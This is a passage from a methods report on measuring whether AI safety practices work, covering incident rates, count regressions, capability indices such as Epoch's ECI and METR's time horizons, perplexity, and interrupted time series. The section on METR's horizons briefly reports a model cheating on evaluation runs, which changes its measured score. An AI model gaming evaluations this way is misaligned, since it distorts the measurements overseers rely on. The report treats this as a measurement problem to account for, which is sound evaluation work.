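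*Underwriting the Agent Economy* uses a broader measure for chatbots and other leading AI systems, an index that combines business spending, monthly users and tokens (the small pieces of text that models process). Each of these can grow for reasons unrelated to risk. If a new kind of model uses ten times as many tokens to answer the same question, incidents per token fall by 90% even though each answer is as risky as before.

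Usage still grew much faster than incidents when the report left out one or two of the index's components at a time. This is reasonable evidence of the general direction, but it rests on only three yearly values. The incident index also includes company bans and moderation reports, so a filter that catches more misuse could raise it. This makes the index unsuitable for testing filters.

Errors in these estimates matter because a change in the rate depends on four numbers: harm and exposure in each of two periods. Mengesha and colleagues attach a margin of error to each number and use repeated random draws to see how often the conclusion changes. For example, if estimated harm triples and estimated exposure doubles, the estimated rate rises by half. But if each of the four numbers could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the chance that the true rate rose is only about 72%. This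 figure assumes the errors are independent; the trend is more reliable if a source misses the same share of incidents every year. Mengesha and colleagues recommend giving no estimate when the plausible range for a quantity spans more than a factor of 100.

### A regression for incident counts

A count regression combines the remaining corrections. Abraham and colleagues fitted one to monthly deepfake incidents. With an extra term for the dose of a safety practice, it becomes:

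*log(μₜ) = β₀ + β₁t + β₂t² + β₃Mₜ + δDₜ + log(Eₜ)*

Here μₜ is the expected number of incidents in month *t*, and β₀ sets the starting rate. The two time terms describe the underlying trend and allow it to curve. Mₜ is media attention, which Abraham and colleagues measured using Google searches for "deepfake". Dₜ is the dose, from zero to one, and δ is the effect the evaluator wants to estimate.

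The last term, the logarithm of exposure, is called the offset. It has no coefficient to estimate, so the model assumes that doubling use doubles the number of incidents if nothing else changes. Moving it to the left side gives log(μₜ/Eₜ), the logarithm of the incident rate.

Suppose a model causes 0.2 incidents per million requests and receives 50 million requests a month, so the expected count is ten incidents a month. The developer then introduces a filter that prevents a quarter of incidents, while use doubles. The expected count rises to 15, but the rate falls to 0.15 per million. The regression would estimate δ as about −0.29, the logarithm of 0.75, which corresponds to the 25% reduction.

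The media term is harder to interpret. In the deepfake data, a one-standard-deviation rise in searches was associated with 88% more recorded incidents, although this was not statistically significant. Attention probably leads people to find and report more cases, but serious cases also attract attention. If a practice reduces both harm and news coverage, adjusting for coverage will hide part of its effect. It is therefore safer to run the model with and without the media term, and to distrust a result that depends on it.

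The evaluator must also choose how much random variation to expect. A Poisson regression assumes that incidents occur independently, which makes the variance of the count equal to its mean. A negative binomial regression allows for clusters, such as several copies of one successful fraud. Its variance is μ + αμ², where a larger α means more clustering. With an expected count of ten, the chance of seeing three or fewer incidents is about 1% under the Poisson model and 20% under the negative binomial with α = 0.5. An evaluator who wrongly used the Poisson model could easily mistake a quiet month for a sign that a safety practice had worked. Both models can handle months with no incidents, which made up 57% of the self-driving series.

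The choice between a Poisson and a negative binomial model depends partly on the earlier corrections. When Abraham and colleagues counted self-driving incidents by the date they happened, the variance was only 1.2 times the mean, and the Poisson model fitted almost as well as the negative binomial. Counting by report date gave much greater variation, because one dramatic crash leads to many articles.

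The deepfake analysis used an α of 1.5, even though 0.5 fitted the data better, to preserve more of the variation for a later step. This made the margins of error somewhat too wide, so the lack of a significant media effect is weak evidence that media attention doesn't matter. Someone testing a safety practice should use the α that fits best.

### Checking media reports against mandatory ones

California's collision reports can be used to test how well a media-based series works. The state requires companies that test automated vehicles to report each collision within ten days, and it penalises those that don't. Abraham and colleagues compared these reports with the vehicle incidents in the AI Incident Database from January 2019 to February 2025. The database had at most four incidents a month, while the state received up to 22 reports.

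The two series barely moved together. Their correlation was 0.123, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none, so variation in one accounts for only about 1.5% of variation in the other. Late reporting doesn't explain the weak correlation. When Abraham and colleagues shifted one series by up to six months in either direction, the highest correlation was 0.199, still not statistically significant.

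They also used each series to sort the months into six phases, from no recorded incidents to persistently high risk. The series agreed on the phase in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. This gives a kappa of 0.062, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

The kappa makes the database look somewhat worse than it is. The database had no incidents in 54% of the months, which put those months in a phase that the state's data never reached. In the other months, the phases agreed about a third of the time. The correlation is stronger evidence of a mismatch, though part of the mismatch arises because the database includes incidents outside California and Tesla crashes in which a human was supervising. The database can still be useful for discovering new kinds of failure, but it can't replace a collision count.

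The difference is clearest after Cruise's suspension in October 2023, when its collisions nearly disappeared from the mandatory reports but the database showed a small rise. The mandatory reports count the collisions correctly, but the drop does not show that Cruise's cars became safer, because the cars were off the road and a collision rate cannot be calculated without miles driven.

Even the rate for a whole industry can mislead after a suspension, because it can fall without any car driving better. Suppose one company has eight collisions in 400,000 miles and another has six in 600,000. Together they have 14 per million miles. If the first company stops driving, the industry's rate drops to ten per million.

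The right measure depends on how the practice works. A filter is supposed to make each use safer, so its effect should appear in the incident rate. A suspension prevents harm by reducing use, so dividing incidents by exposure would remove the effect the evaluator wants to measure. Staged releases can do both, so evaluating them requires both an incident count and a rate.

### What the annual totals mean

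The most widely quoted incident figures are annual totals for AI as a whole. *The Watchtower Imperative*, for example, cites Stanford's AI Index for a total of 362 incidents in 2025. That count comes from the AI Incident Database and is 55% higher than the 2024 count. Many real harms never reach the database, but it also includes allegations and near misses, so 362 is not strictly a minimum for actual harm.

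The total is also a poor guide to whether AI became more dangerous to use. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that business spending on the most advanced AI grew by more than 300% in 2025, so incidents per dollar of that spending fell by at least 61%. That drop doesn't show that AI became safer, because many of the incidents had nothing to do with business spending. At 13.2 a month, deepfakes alone would account for about 106 incidents between February and September, more than a quarter of the year's total.

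An evaluator should therefore start with the incidents that the practice could have prevented, which can shrink the series considerably. Mumtaz and colleagues began with 1,123 relevant incidents and had 568 left after excluding malicious misuse and pure misinformation. A narrower question leaves far fewer, as in the search for chatbot conversations about self-harm, where only eight entries from 2024 and 2025 concerned individual people.

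## Turning model scores into a usable capability series

Testing whether a pause or another safety practice slowed AI development requires a capability series, a record of model performance ordered by date. An evaluator can count incidents, but has to infer capability from test scores, and each test is informative for only a short time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) points out that models of different ability can all score 0% on a test that is too hard for them, or 100% on one that is too easy.

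Two public series avoid this problem. The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete at a given success rate.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The ECI uses item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had taken different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

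*expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α[C − D]))*

C is the model's capability (its ECI), D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which determines how quickly scores rise as models improve. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Epoch gives the example of two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes.

| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
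|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

The same ten-point improvement raises the score by 20 percentage points on one benchmark and 47 on the other. An evaluator who followed only one benchmark could therefore see a fast or a slow trend in the same models, depending on which one they chose.

Epoch estimates every capability, difficulty and slope together. Until November 2026, it looked for the single best-fitting set of values and estimated uncertainty by repeating the calculation on resampled data. On 4 November, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* announced a Bayesian version that produces a probability distribution for each value. Epoch now publishes the mean of each AI model's capability distribution and a 90% credible interval, which has a 90% probability of containing the true value if the statistical model is right. It includes an AI model only if at least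 four of its benchmark scores are between 10% and 90%.

The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Those two scores have no uncertainty, and every other model's uncertainty interval describes its position relative to them. The calculation ignores release dates, so it cannot smooth a sudden slowdown into the earlier trend, which is useful for studying a pause.

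In data that Epoch AI downloaded on 1 September 2026, before the change of method, Claude Fable 5 had the highest score, 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8. Epoch estimates recent growth at 14 points a year, which is faster than before the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At that rate, Fable 5's interval covers more than five months of progress. The interval for GPT-5.1, which scored close to the GPT-5 anchor, was about a third as wide. By mid-November, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra topped the index.

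### METR's time horizon

METR uses a unit that is easier to grasp, the time skilled people need to complete a task. It measures this time for a set of tasks and then has AI models attempt the same ones. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that the original version combined three task sets to cover a wide range of difficulty. One contains 66 fragments of software work that each take a person one to 30 seconds, while another gives human experts eight hours per problem.

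METR then fits an S-shaped curve to the model's successes and failures:

*chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β[log₂ h − log₂ t]))*

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the model had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes on METR's older task suite. Those two values imply a β of about 0.4, which gives a shallow curve. The model would complete about 60% of tasks half as long as its 50% horizon and 40% of tasks twice as long.

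A shallow curve makes the horizon hard to locate. The upper end of Opus 4.5's range was above 20 hours, which METR attributed to limited test data. The problem has since grown because the best models now complete most of the tasks. In May 2026, METR put Claude Mythos Preview's 50% horizon at 16 hours or more, and it considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

The scoring rule can greatly change a model's measured time horizon. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, is 11.3, 71 or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counts the runs in which the model cheated. The highest value is about 24 times the lowest, a difference equivalent to a year and a half of progress if horizons double every four months.

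The rule matters even more for a safety practice that reduces cheating, because the practice would change the measured horizon even if the model's skill stayed the same. The horizon would fall if METR counted cheated runs as successes, and rise if it counted them as failures, since some honest attempts succeed.

### Records, averages and scales

Epoch fits its trend to models that set a record at release. A series of all named releases can differ from that trend, as the ECI values for summer 2026 show.

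| Month | Record at the end of the month | Average of new models | New models in Epoch's table |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | 162.5 | 151.4 | 7 |
| July 2026 | 162.5 | 154.7 | 12 |
| August 2026 | 162.5 | 156.0 | 5 |

The record did not change for almost 12 weeks, while the average rose by more than four points. OpenAI's two-week training pause fell within this period, but the flat record is weak evidence that the pause had an effect. Fable 5 had set the record on 9 June, about six weeks before the earliest date the pause could have begun, and earlier records had also lasted about three months.

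The average is no better as evidence that the pause had no effect, because it depends on which models developers happen to release. OpenAI's three models of 9 July range from 156.2 to 161.1, and small, cheap models can score much lower. For a practice at one company, the most useful series contains that company's best model at each date, because an industry-wide record can rise during the company's pause if a competitor releases a better model.

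The choice of scale also affects how large a slowdown looks. Time horizons are usually plotted on a logarithmic scale, where steady doubling is a straight line. If a hypothetical developer's horizon doubles every four months apart from a three-month pause, it will be 4.8 hours when it would otherwise have been 8, and 38 hours a year later instead of 64. The gap grows from about 3 hours to 26, but on both dates the horizon is about 40% shorter than it would have been without the pause.

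Measured in hours, the pause therefore looks like a lasting slowdown. On the logarithmic scale, it is a level change of three-quarters of a doubling, a much more accurate description because development resumed at its old pace. The evaluator should choose the scale before seeing the outcome, preferably the one on which the earlier trend was closest to a straight line.

### Joining two versions of a measure

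A fixed set of tests eventually becomes too easy, so a long series has to change its tests. This can create a false break, much like a change in the rules for reporting incidents. On METR's newer suite, Opus 4.5 scored 320 minutes in the table of January 2026, compared with 289 on the older one. The model was the same, but its horizon was 11% longer. (METR corrected its method again that March, which lowered recent values by up to 20%.)

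Evaluators can fix this by scoring several models on both versions and estimating how the two sets of scores are related. The scores below are invented, for three models released a year apart.

| Model | Older suite | Newer suite |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 minute | 0.5 minutes |
| Second | 16 minutes | 16 minutes |
| Third | 256 minutes | 512 minutes |

Horizons double at a constant rate on each suite, four times a year on the older one and five times a year on the newer one. If the evaluator used the older suite for the first two models and the newer suite for the third, progress would appear to accelerate from four doublings a year to five. Scores can be converted between the suites with *log₂(new) = −1 + 1.25 × log₂(old)*, so a model that scored 64 minutes on the older suite would score about 91 minutes on the newer one.

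Testing only one model on both suites could not have revealed this. The second model, for example, scores the same on both, which would suggest that no conversion was necessary. The models tested on both suites should include weak and strong ones, and some from before and after the practice began. Developers often withdraw old models, so whoever runs the tests should use both versions for a while before dropping the older one.

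The ECI links old and new benchmarks automatically through models that took both. As a result, old scores can change. Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that a model's ECI may shift when Epoch adds other models or benchmarks, even without new results for that model. An evaluator should therefore take the entire series from one edition instead of adding the latest scores to an old download. This is especially important if the series spans the November change of method.

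Anthropic maintains its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, called the AECI. It covers about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on one of the company's model reports. Few results connect the AECI to Epoch's public data, so a score of 160 on one index may not indicate the same capability as 160 on the other.

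### Release dates and training dates

A public capability series normally uses release dates, but a model's abilities exist before its release. A staged release can lengthen the delay between training and public release without slowing development. In the invented example below, a developer normally finishes training a model every four months and releases it a month later. In the first case, it adds two months of staged access before each public release, starting with model C. In the second, it keeps its usual release schedule after training but pauses training for two months before finishing model C.

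| Model | Public release in both cases | Training finished, with staged release | Training finished, with pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | February | January | January |
| B | June | May | May |
| C | December | September | November |
| D | April | January | March |

The public dates are identical, so they can't distinguish the two cases, but the training dates can. With a staged release, the developer still finishes a model every four months, and its internal capability never falls behind. This matters for risk because staff and internal agents may use a model for months before the public does.

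An internal series should record when each model finished training, when employees gained access and when each group of customers gained access. Its test scores should all come from the same stage of development, because a half-trained model's scores are not comparable with a finished model's. Even the public release date can be ambiguous. Epoch's table lists a version of GPT-4 Turbo under the name "Nov 2023" but gives its release date as 25 January 2024.

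### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is the most detailed outside look at an internal series. METR worked with Anthropic's data from 12 August to 29 October. It saw training data, computing figures and results for unreleased models, and interviewed staff, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

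METR estimated that Anthropic's AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Its overall judgement is a wider range, from 1.3 to 3 times the pace of March 2024 to October 2025. Such a ratio comes from fitting one straight line to the scores before a chosen date and another to the scores after it, then dividing the second slope by the first.

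One of Anthropic's earlier model reports gave a ratio of 1.7, and METR raised it to 1.9 by including newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them, which finished training in July, in August to September, and in September to October. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi argues that a single jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models could explain the data from the public models alone, but he thinks that explanation fails once the internal models are included.

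However, the difference between 1.7 and 1.9 is well within the margin of error. The additional models are better evidence about the shape of the trend than about its exact rate. The estimate also averages over a year, so it cannot show whether Anthropic's several-week pause of higher-risk training environments that summer had any effect.

The cause of the acceleration is less certain. METR is confident that it did not come from faster growth in the computing power used for training, and guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of it. If the causes' contributions add up, Anthropic would have progressed about 1.2 times as fast as before without that help. In informal polls, employees estimated that the latest model made them up to 12 times as productive, but METR treats this as very weak evidence. A person can finish many tasks faster without the whole company speeding up by the same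 factor.

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technology writer Ramez Naam raises two other explanations. He attributes much of Anthropic's public acceleration to catching up with the leading models, and cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that increased spending and other inputs appear to explain much of it. This does not necessarily contradict METR, which ruled out only a faster increase in training compute, because money can also buy researchers, data and experiments. METR warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which could exaggerate the gain, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow.

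Outsiders cannot settle the question because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the removal makes METR's work harder to check, but argues that publishing the causes would help others go faster. Disclosing only scores and training dates would reveal less about the causes and still let an outside evaluator test for a slowdown.

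Internal capability can also determine when a safety practice begins. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. If a developer introduces safeguards in response to unusually rapid progress, a later return to the normal pace could look like an effect of the safeguards.

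### Perplexity as a pacing measure

OpenAI has proposed a simpler internal measure. During pretraining, the first main stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a large collection of text. Perplexity measures how well it does this on text it has not seen. Log-perplexity is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct token, and lower is better.

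If a model gives the correct token a probability of one half in one place and one eighth in another, its log-perplexity over the two is about 1.39. Its perplexity is e to that power, or 4, the same as for a choice among four equally likely tokens.

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, lists the company's test scores from GPT-3.5 onwards. The test is a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's own code that the company keeps out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. The table converts some of the scores into the geometric mean of the probabilities that a model gave to the correct tokens.

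| Model | Log-perplexity | Probability of the correct token | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| An unnamed later model | 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Unknown |

Pachocki proposes that developers agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measures, and not cross it until they reach a specific milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he has not proposed a first limit or a date. His chart shows a steep acceleration in 2026, which OpenAI attributes mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and to a lesser extent to automation.

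The most serious objection is that perplexity misses improvements made after pretraining. thezvi observes that OpenAI's perplexity score barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later, while the ECI rose from 126.2 to 153.3. Anyone using perplexity alone to pace development would have concluded that capabilities had barely improved.

For the same reason, perplexity could not measure the direct effect of OpenAI's two-week pause, which covered only reinforcement learning, a later stage of training. Pachocki acknowledges this limitation and proposes combining perplexity with other measurements, but that solves the problem only if those measurements cover later training. Perplexity may be the better measure for a pause in pretraining, because it excludes the later work that could hide a slowdown.

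Comparing models from different companies is difficult because their tokenizers, the programs that divide text into tokens, differ. Suppose one model's tokenizer splits a 1,000-byte file into 250 tokens, with an average loss of 0.8 per token, and another's splits it into 200 tokens, with an average loss of 1.0. Both models have a total loss of 200, so they predict the file equally well, but the second model's log-perplexity, which is its average loss per token, is 25% higher. Dividing the total loss by the number of bytes gives both models the same score. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, suggests this solution, which is usually expressed in bits per byte.

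With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft has already made one direct comparison by testing its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's code with the same tokenizer. It reported a result of 0.819, which Suleyman puts in the same range as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. Most companies would need a new shared test, though, and the choice of text would still favour some of them. A model trained mainly on code will predict code better than an equally capable model trained mainly on prose.

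thezvi's reply is that comparisons between companies can wait, and that the path of scores within one family of models is the most important thing at first. This is also what an evaluator of one company's safety practice needs. But even a single company's series can break. OpenAI changed its tokenizer with GPT-4o, and thezvi reports a concern that the chart may not correct for this. The researcher Toby Ord has separately suggested that the shape of the curve could be an artefact of the measurement, which thezvi doubts.

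Some text is also inherently unpredictable, so the score has an unknown floor above zero. If the floor is 0.6, lowering the score from 0.76 to 0.70 removes 38% of the avoidable error. If the floor is 0.3, the same change removes only 13%. Slower improvement in perplexity could therefore mean that a pause worked, or only that the remaining error is harder to remove.

### Benchmarks and real work

Rising benchmark scores may also overstate progress on the work that matters. Naam compares time horizons projected from benchmarks with records of AI performance on research tasks at two companies. AI succeeded 80% of the time on tasks about nine minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes Naam's upward adjustment for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools. The benchmark projections were 41 times as long as the Google figure and 33 times as long as the OpenAI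 figure.

METR expected part of this gap, because an expert in a field can finish a task up to ten times as fast as the generally skilled people METR timed. Naam attributes much of the rest to real work being messier than benchmarks, which favour tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong. He also finds that OpenAI's real-task horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's trend predicted.

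That is useful evidence against converting a benchmark score directly into hours of real work. The evidence on growth is weaker because it covers a few months at one company, and OpenAI describes its measurements as preliminary. Researchers may also have given better models harder and vaguer tasks as they came to trust them, which could hold down the success rate even as the models improve. Testing each new model on the same sample of real tasks would avoid this.

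In a small published test in November 2026, Epoch gave six models, including the two leaders on its index, tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. A safety practice could slow progress on benchmarks without slowing progress on this kind of work, or the reverse.

A more basic objection is that capability has no natural unit. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no existing measure is an interval scale, on which each additional unit represents the same amount of improvement. If three models released a year apart have horizons of one, two and four hours, the yearly gain doubles when measured in hours but stays constant when measured in doublings, and both descriptions fit the data. METR's ratio of 1.9 has the same weakness, because it assumes that a point gained on the AECI in 2026 represents as much improvement as a point gained in 2024.

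This is a strong argument against treating small changes in slope as facts about capability itself, but it applies less to questions about time. If a developer reached a particular level in June instead of April, the delay is two months whether the chart uses hours, doublings or index points. The scale still affects the estimate when the April date comes from extending a trend, so the evaluator should repeat the calculation on at least one other reasonable scale. Months of delay are also easier to compare with the length of a pause.

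## Interrupted time series when the date is known

An evaluator who has a consistent series and a firm date for the practice can use an interrupted time series (ITS). This design fits one trend to the data before the date and another to the data after it, and uses the extended earlier trend as the counterfactual. The usual statistical method is segmented regression, a small extension of an ordinary straight-line fit. *Evaluation of statistical methods used in the analysis of interrupted time series*, a simulation study, gives the equation as:

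*Yₜ = β₀ + β₁t + β₂Dₜ + β₃(t − T)Dₜ + εₜ*

Yₜ is the outcome in month *t*, such as an incident count or a capability score. β₀ is the baseline, the height of the line at month zero, and β₁ is the earlier trend, the amount the line rises each month before the practice. Dₜ is zero before the practice and one afterwards, so the next two terms apply only once the practice is in force. β₂ is the level change, and β₃ is the slope change, which adds up month by month from date *T*. εₜ is the error, the difference between the observed value and the fitted line.

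Suppose monthly incidents follow 20 + *t* for 24 months, rising from 21 to 44. A practice then lowers the level by 6 and the slope by 0.5 for the next 12 months. With *T* set to 24 and no random variation, the regression would give β₀ = 20, β₁ = 1, β₂ = −6 and β₃ = −0.5.

| Month | Earlier trend continued | With the practice | Incidents prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 45 | 38.5 | 6.5 |
| 30 | 50 | 41 | 9 |
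| 36 | 56 | 44 | 12 |
| Average, months 25 to 36 | 50.5 | 41.25 | 9.25 |

The plain average rises from 32.5 incidents a month to 41.25. But the later average is 9.25 incidents a month (18%) below the projected trend, so the practice prevented 111 incidents over the year.

Describing this effect takes both coefficients. The practice prevents 14% of incidents in its first month and 21% in its twelfth, so the evaluator should report the effect at a stated date or over a stated period. The level change also depends on where the count of months begins. The simulation study counts the first month of the practice as zero, not one. With that numbering, the fitted line would be the same, but the reported level change would be −6.5.

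### Autocorrelation

Real counts scatter around the line, and neighbouring months often fall on the same side of it. For example, a deepfake scandal in March may keep journalists searching for similar cases in April. This resemblance between neighbouring observations is called autocorrelation. The simulation study represents it as:

*εₜ = ρεₜ₋₁ + wₜ*

Here wₜ is fresh random noise and ρ is the strength of the autocorrelation, from −1 to 1. If ρ is 0.5, half of each month's error carries over into the next month.

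Ordinary regression treats every month as independent evidence, so its margins of error are too narrow when autocorrelation is positive. For a simple average with an autocorrelation (ρ) of 0.5, 24 months contain about as much information as eight independent months. In a long series with the same ρ, a test designed to give a false alarm 5% of the time would give one about 26% of the time.

*What is the impact of psychiatric decision units*, the protocol for a study of mental health care, sensibly calls for plotting the errors and applying the Durbin-Watson test, then using simple regression only if there is no significant autocorrelation. The test statistic is near 2 if neighbouring errors are unrelated and near 1 if their correlation, ρ, is about 0.5. The test often misses autocorrelation in a short series, so passing it does not prove that the errors are independent.

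Two common remedies for autocorrelation are generalised least squares, which estimates the autocorrelation and accounts for it when fitting the lines, and Newey-West standard errors, which leave the fitted lines unchanged and correct the margins of error. There are other options, and *Comparison of six statistical methods for interrupted time series studies* applies six methods to 190 published series.

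Assumptions about the errors can change the result. *Nursing workforce trends in Kazakhstan, 2003–2024* estimates that annual growth in nurses per 10,000 people fell by 2.16 after 2014, from 2.41 to 0.25. This slope change barely moved when the researchers changed their assumptions about the errors, but the level change shrank by about a third, to −5.45. The level change was still statistically significant (p = 0.001), but the researchers advise against treating it as a real effect because it depends so much on the model. Someone evaluating an AI safety practice should run the same check, especially if the series is as short as this one, with only 22 yearly values.

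### Seasons and transition periods

Incidents may also follow the calendar, for example because of elections, holidays or school terms. Suppose a series has no long-term trend, but has five fewer incidents in each month from January to June than in each month from July to December. A practice that has no effect begins in January, after two full years of data. Because those two years end in a high season, a straight line fitted to them slopes upward. Over the next six months, incidents would average almost five a month below the projection.

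The psychiatric protocol accounts for seasonal patterns by giving each month or season its own term in the regression. Monthly terms require 11 extra coefficients, which is a lot for a 24-month baseline that includes each calendar month only twice. A sine and a cosine term need only two, but they can capture only a smooth yearly cycle. Waiting for a full year of data after the practice begins also helps, because the data then include every season both before and after the start.

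When a practice takes several months to introduce, a segmented regression can show an effect that keeps growing after the real effect has leveled off. Suppose a filter prevents four incidents in its first month, eight in its second, and 12 in each month after that. A regression that includes all of the first 12 months would estimate a level change of about −8.2 and an effect that grows by 0.4 incidents each month. Extending that line for another year would give an estimate of more than 18 prevented incidents a month, when the true figure is still 12.

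Leaving out the two transition months gives the correct answer, a steady reduction of 12. The remaining months keep their original numbers so that the earlier trend continues across the gap. OpenAI expanded its monitoring of its own models in stages between August and November 2026, so a monthly series would need a similar gap. If the evaluator knows how much of the activity the practice covered each month, a dose variable is better because it makes use of the transition months.

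The evaluator should choose the length of the gap before looking at the outcome. Otherwise they can easily exclude a month that doesn't fit the expected result by calling it part of the transition.

### Effects that build up or fade

Segmented regression allows for a sudden jump and a steady change in slope, but many effects build up gradually and then level off, or start strongly and fade. George Box and George Tiao offered a way to model these in *Intervention Analysis with Applications to Economic and Environmental Problems* (1975). They used transfer functions, equations that turn the timing of an intervention into the path of its effect. A simple one is:

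*effectₜ = δ × effectₜ₋₁ + ω × inputₜ*

The input is 1 while the practice is in force and 0 otherwise. ω is the immediate effect, and δ is the share of each month's effect that carries over to the next. The table shows two invented cases, both with δ = 0.5.

| Month | Lasting practice, ω = −3 | One-month practice, ω = −6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | −6 |
| 2 | −4.5 | −3 |
| 3 | −5.3 | −1.5 |
| 4 | −5.6 | −0.8 |
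| Eventually | −6 | 0 |

The lasting practice might be a rule that moderators apply better with experience, and the one-month practice might be a mass ban of abusive accounts, whose owners gradually open new ones. The sum of the two patterns can describe a filter that works very well at first, then loses part of its effect as users learn to get around it.

If δ is zero, the lasting practice produces only a level change. If δ is one, its effect grows by the same amount every month without limit, like the slope change in segmented regression. With values in between, the effect levels off, which is often more realistic because a practice cannot prevent more incidents than would have occurred.

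Estimating δ requires several observations while the effect is still changing. In the example above, the lasting practice reaches 94% of its full effect within four months, so in quarterly data it would look almost the same as a sudden step. Lopez Bernal and colleagues describe choosing the expected shape in advance as an essential step that researchers often skip. Choosing in advance is particularly important here because a flexible enough transfer function can make almost any irregular stretch of data look like an effect.

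### Whether the earlier trend would have continued

Interrupted time series analysis assumes that the earlier trend would have continued without the practice. The data cannot prove this, though a long and stable baseline makes it more believable. The assumption fails if something else changed at the same time, or if the developer adopted the practice in response to a spike that would have passed anyway.

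An interrupted time series can also fail because the evaluator fitted the wrong kind of trend. Suppose incidents double every year, from 20 a month after one year to 40 after two and 80 after three, and a practice that has no effect begins after two years. A straight line fitted to the first two years predicts an average of 44.7 incidents a month in the third. The actual average is 59.4, so the practice appears to have increased incidents by a third.

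If incidents grow exponentially, the evaluator can add the same segmented terms to the count regression for incidents, which models counts on a logarithmic scale. The level change is then a percentage change, and the slope change is a change in the growth rate. But this model assumes instead that growth would have continued at a constant rate without the practice. It can exaggerate the practice's effect if growth was already slowing, as happens when most potential users have adopted a product.

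The baseline data are often not enough to tell which trend is right. In the first worked example, incidents rose by exactly one a month for 24 months. A curve that grows by a constant 3.2% a month stays within two incidents of that straight line. A count of 30 typically varies by five or six at random, so nobody could reliably tell the two trends apart in real data.

The two trends diverge quickly after month 24. The curve is two incidents above the straight line in month 25 and 11 above it in month 36. Measured against the curve, the practice prevented 15.2 incidents a month (27%), compared with 9.25 (18%) against the straight line. A good report would give both figures and put more weight on the first few months, when the choice of trend matters less.

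### Tests of AI governance events

Abraham and colleagues leave out most of the segmented regression equation in their before-and-after tests. For each event, they use a t-test to compare the average before with the average after, as if the months were independent. This estimates a change in level but not in slope. They also correct for multiple testing, which limits the expected share of false discoveries among the significant results.

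None of the 17 self-driving events showed a significant change. They were three fatal crashes, eight regulatory actions, three company decisions and three new deployments. With six months on each side, every event that the paper lists individually has a corrected p-value of 0.705. The estimates also look erratic. The risk signal fell by 1.17 standard deviations after the first federal policy on automated vehicles in September 2016, but rose by 1.97 after the second version a year later.

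Abraham and colleagues consider the lack of significant effects informative. They suggest that companies react to crashes so quickly that the six months after an event include both the shock and the response. That may be true of Uber's crash and suspension. But the database recorded only about 0.6 vehicle incidents a month, or fewer than four in each six-month window, so the tests would probably have missed even a real effect.

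The 22 deepfake tests use three months on each side. The table shows the results that Abraham and colleagues report individually.

| Event | Date | Average before | Average after | Change | Corrected p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas law on election deepfakes | September 2019 | −0.54 | −1.08 | −0.54 | 0.305 |
| Facebook's detection contest | December 2019 | −1.42 | +0.35 | +1.77 | 0.006 |
| California deepfake law | January 2020 | −1.08 | +0.01 | +1.09 | 0.146 |
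| TikTok policy update | August 2020 | +0.05 | −1.73 | −1.78 | 0.002 |
| Bletchley Declaration on AI safety | November 2023 | −0.41 | +0.03 | +0.44 | 0.288 |
| EU AI Act enters into force | August 2024 | −0.43 | −0.14 | +0.29 | 0.068 |

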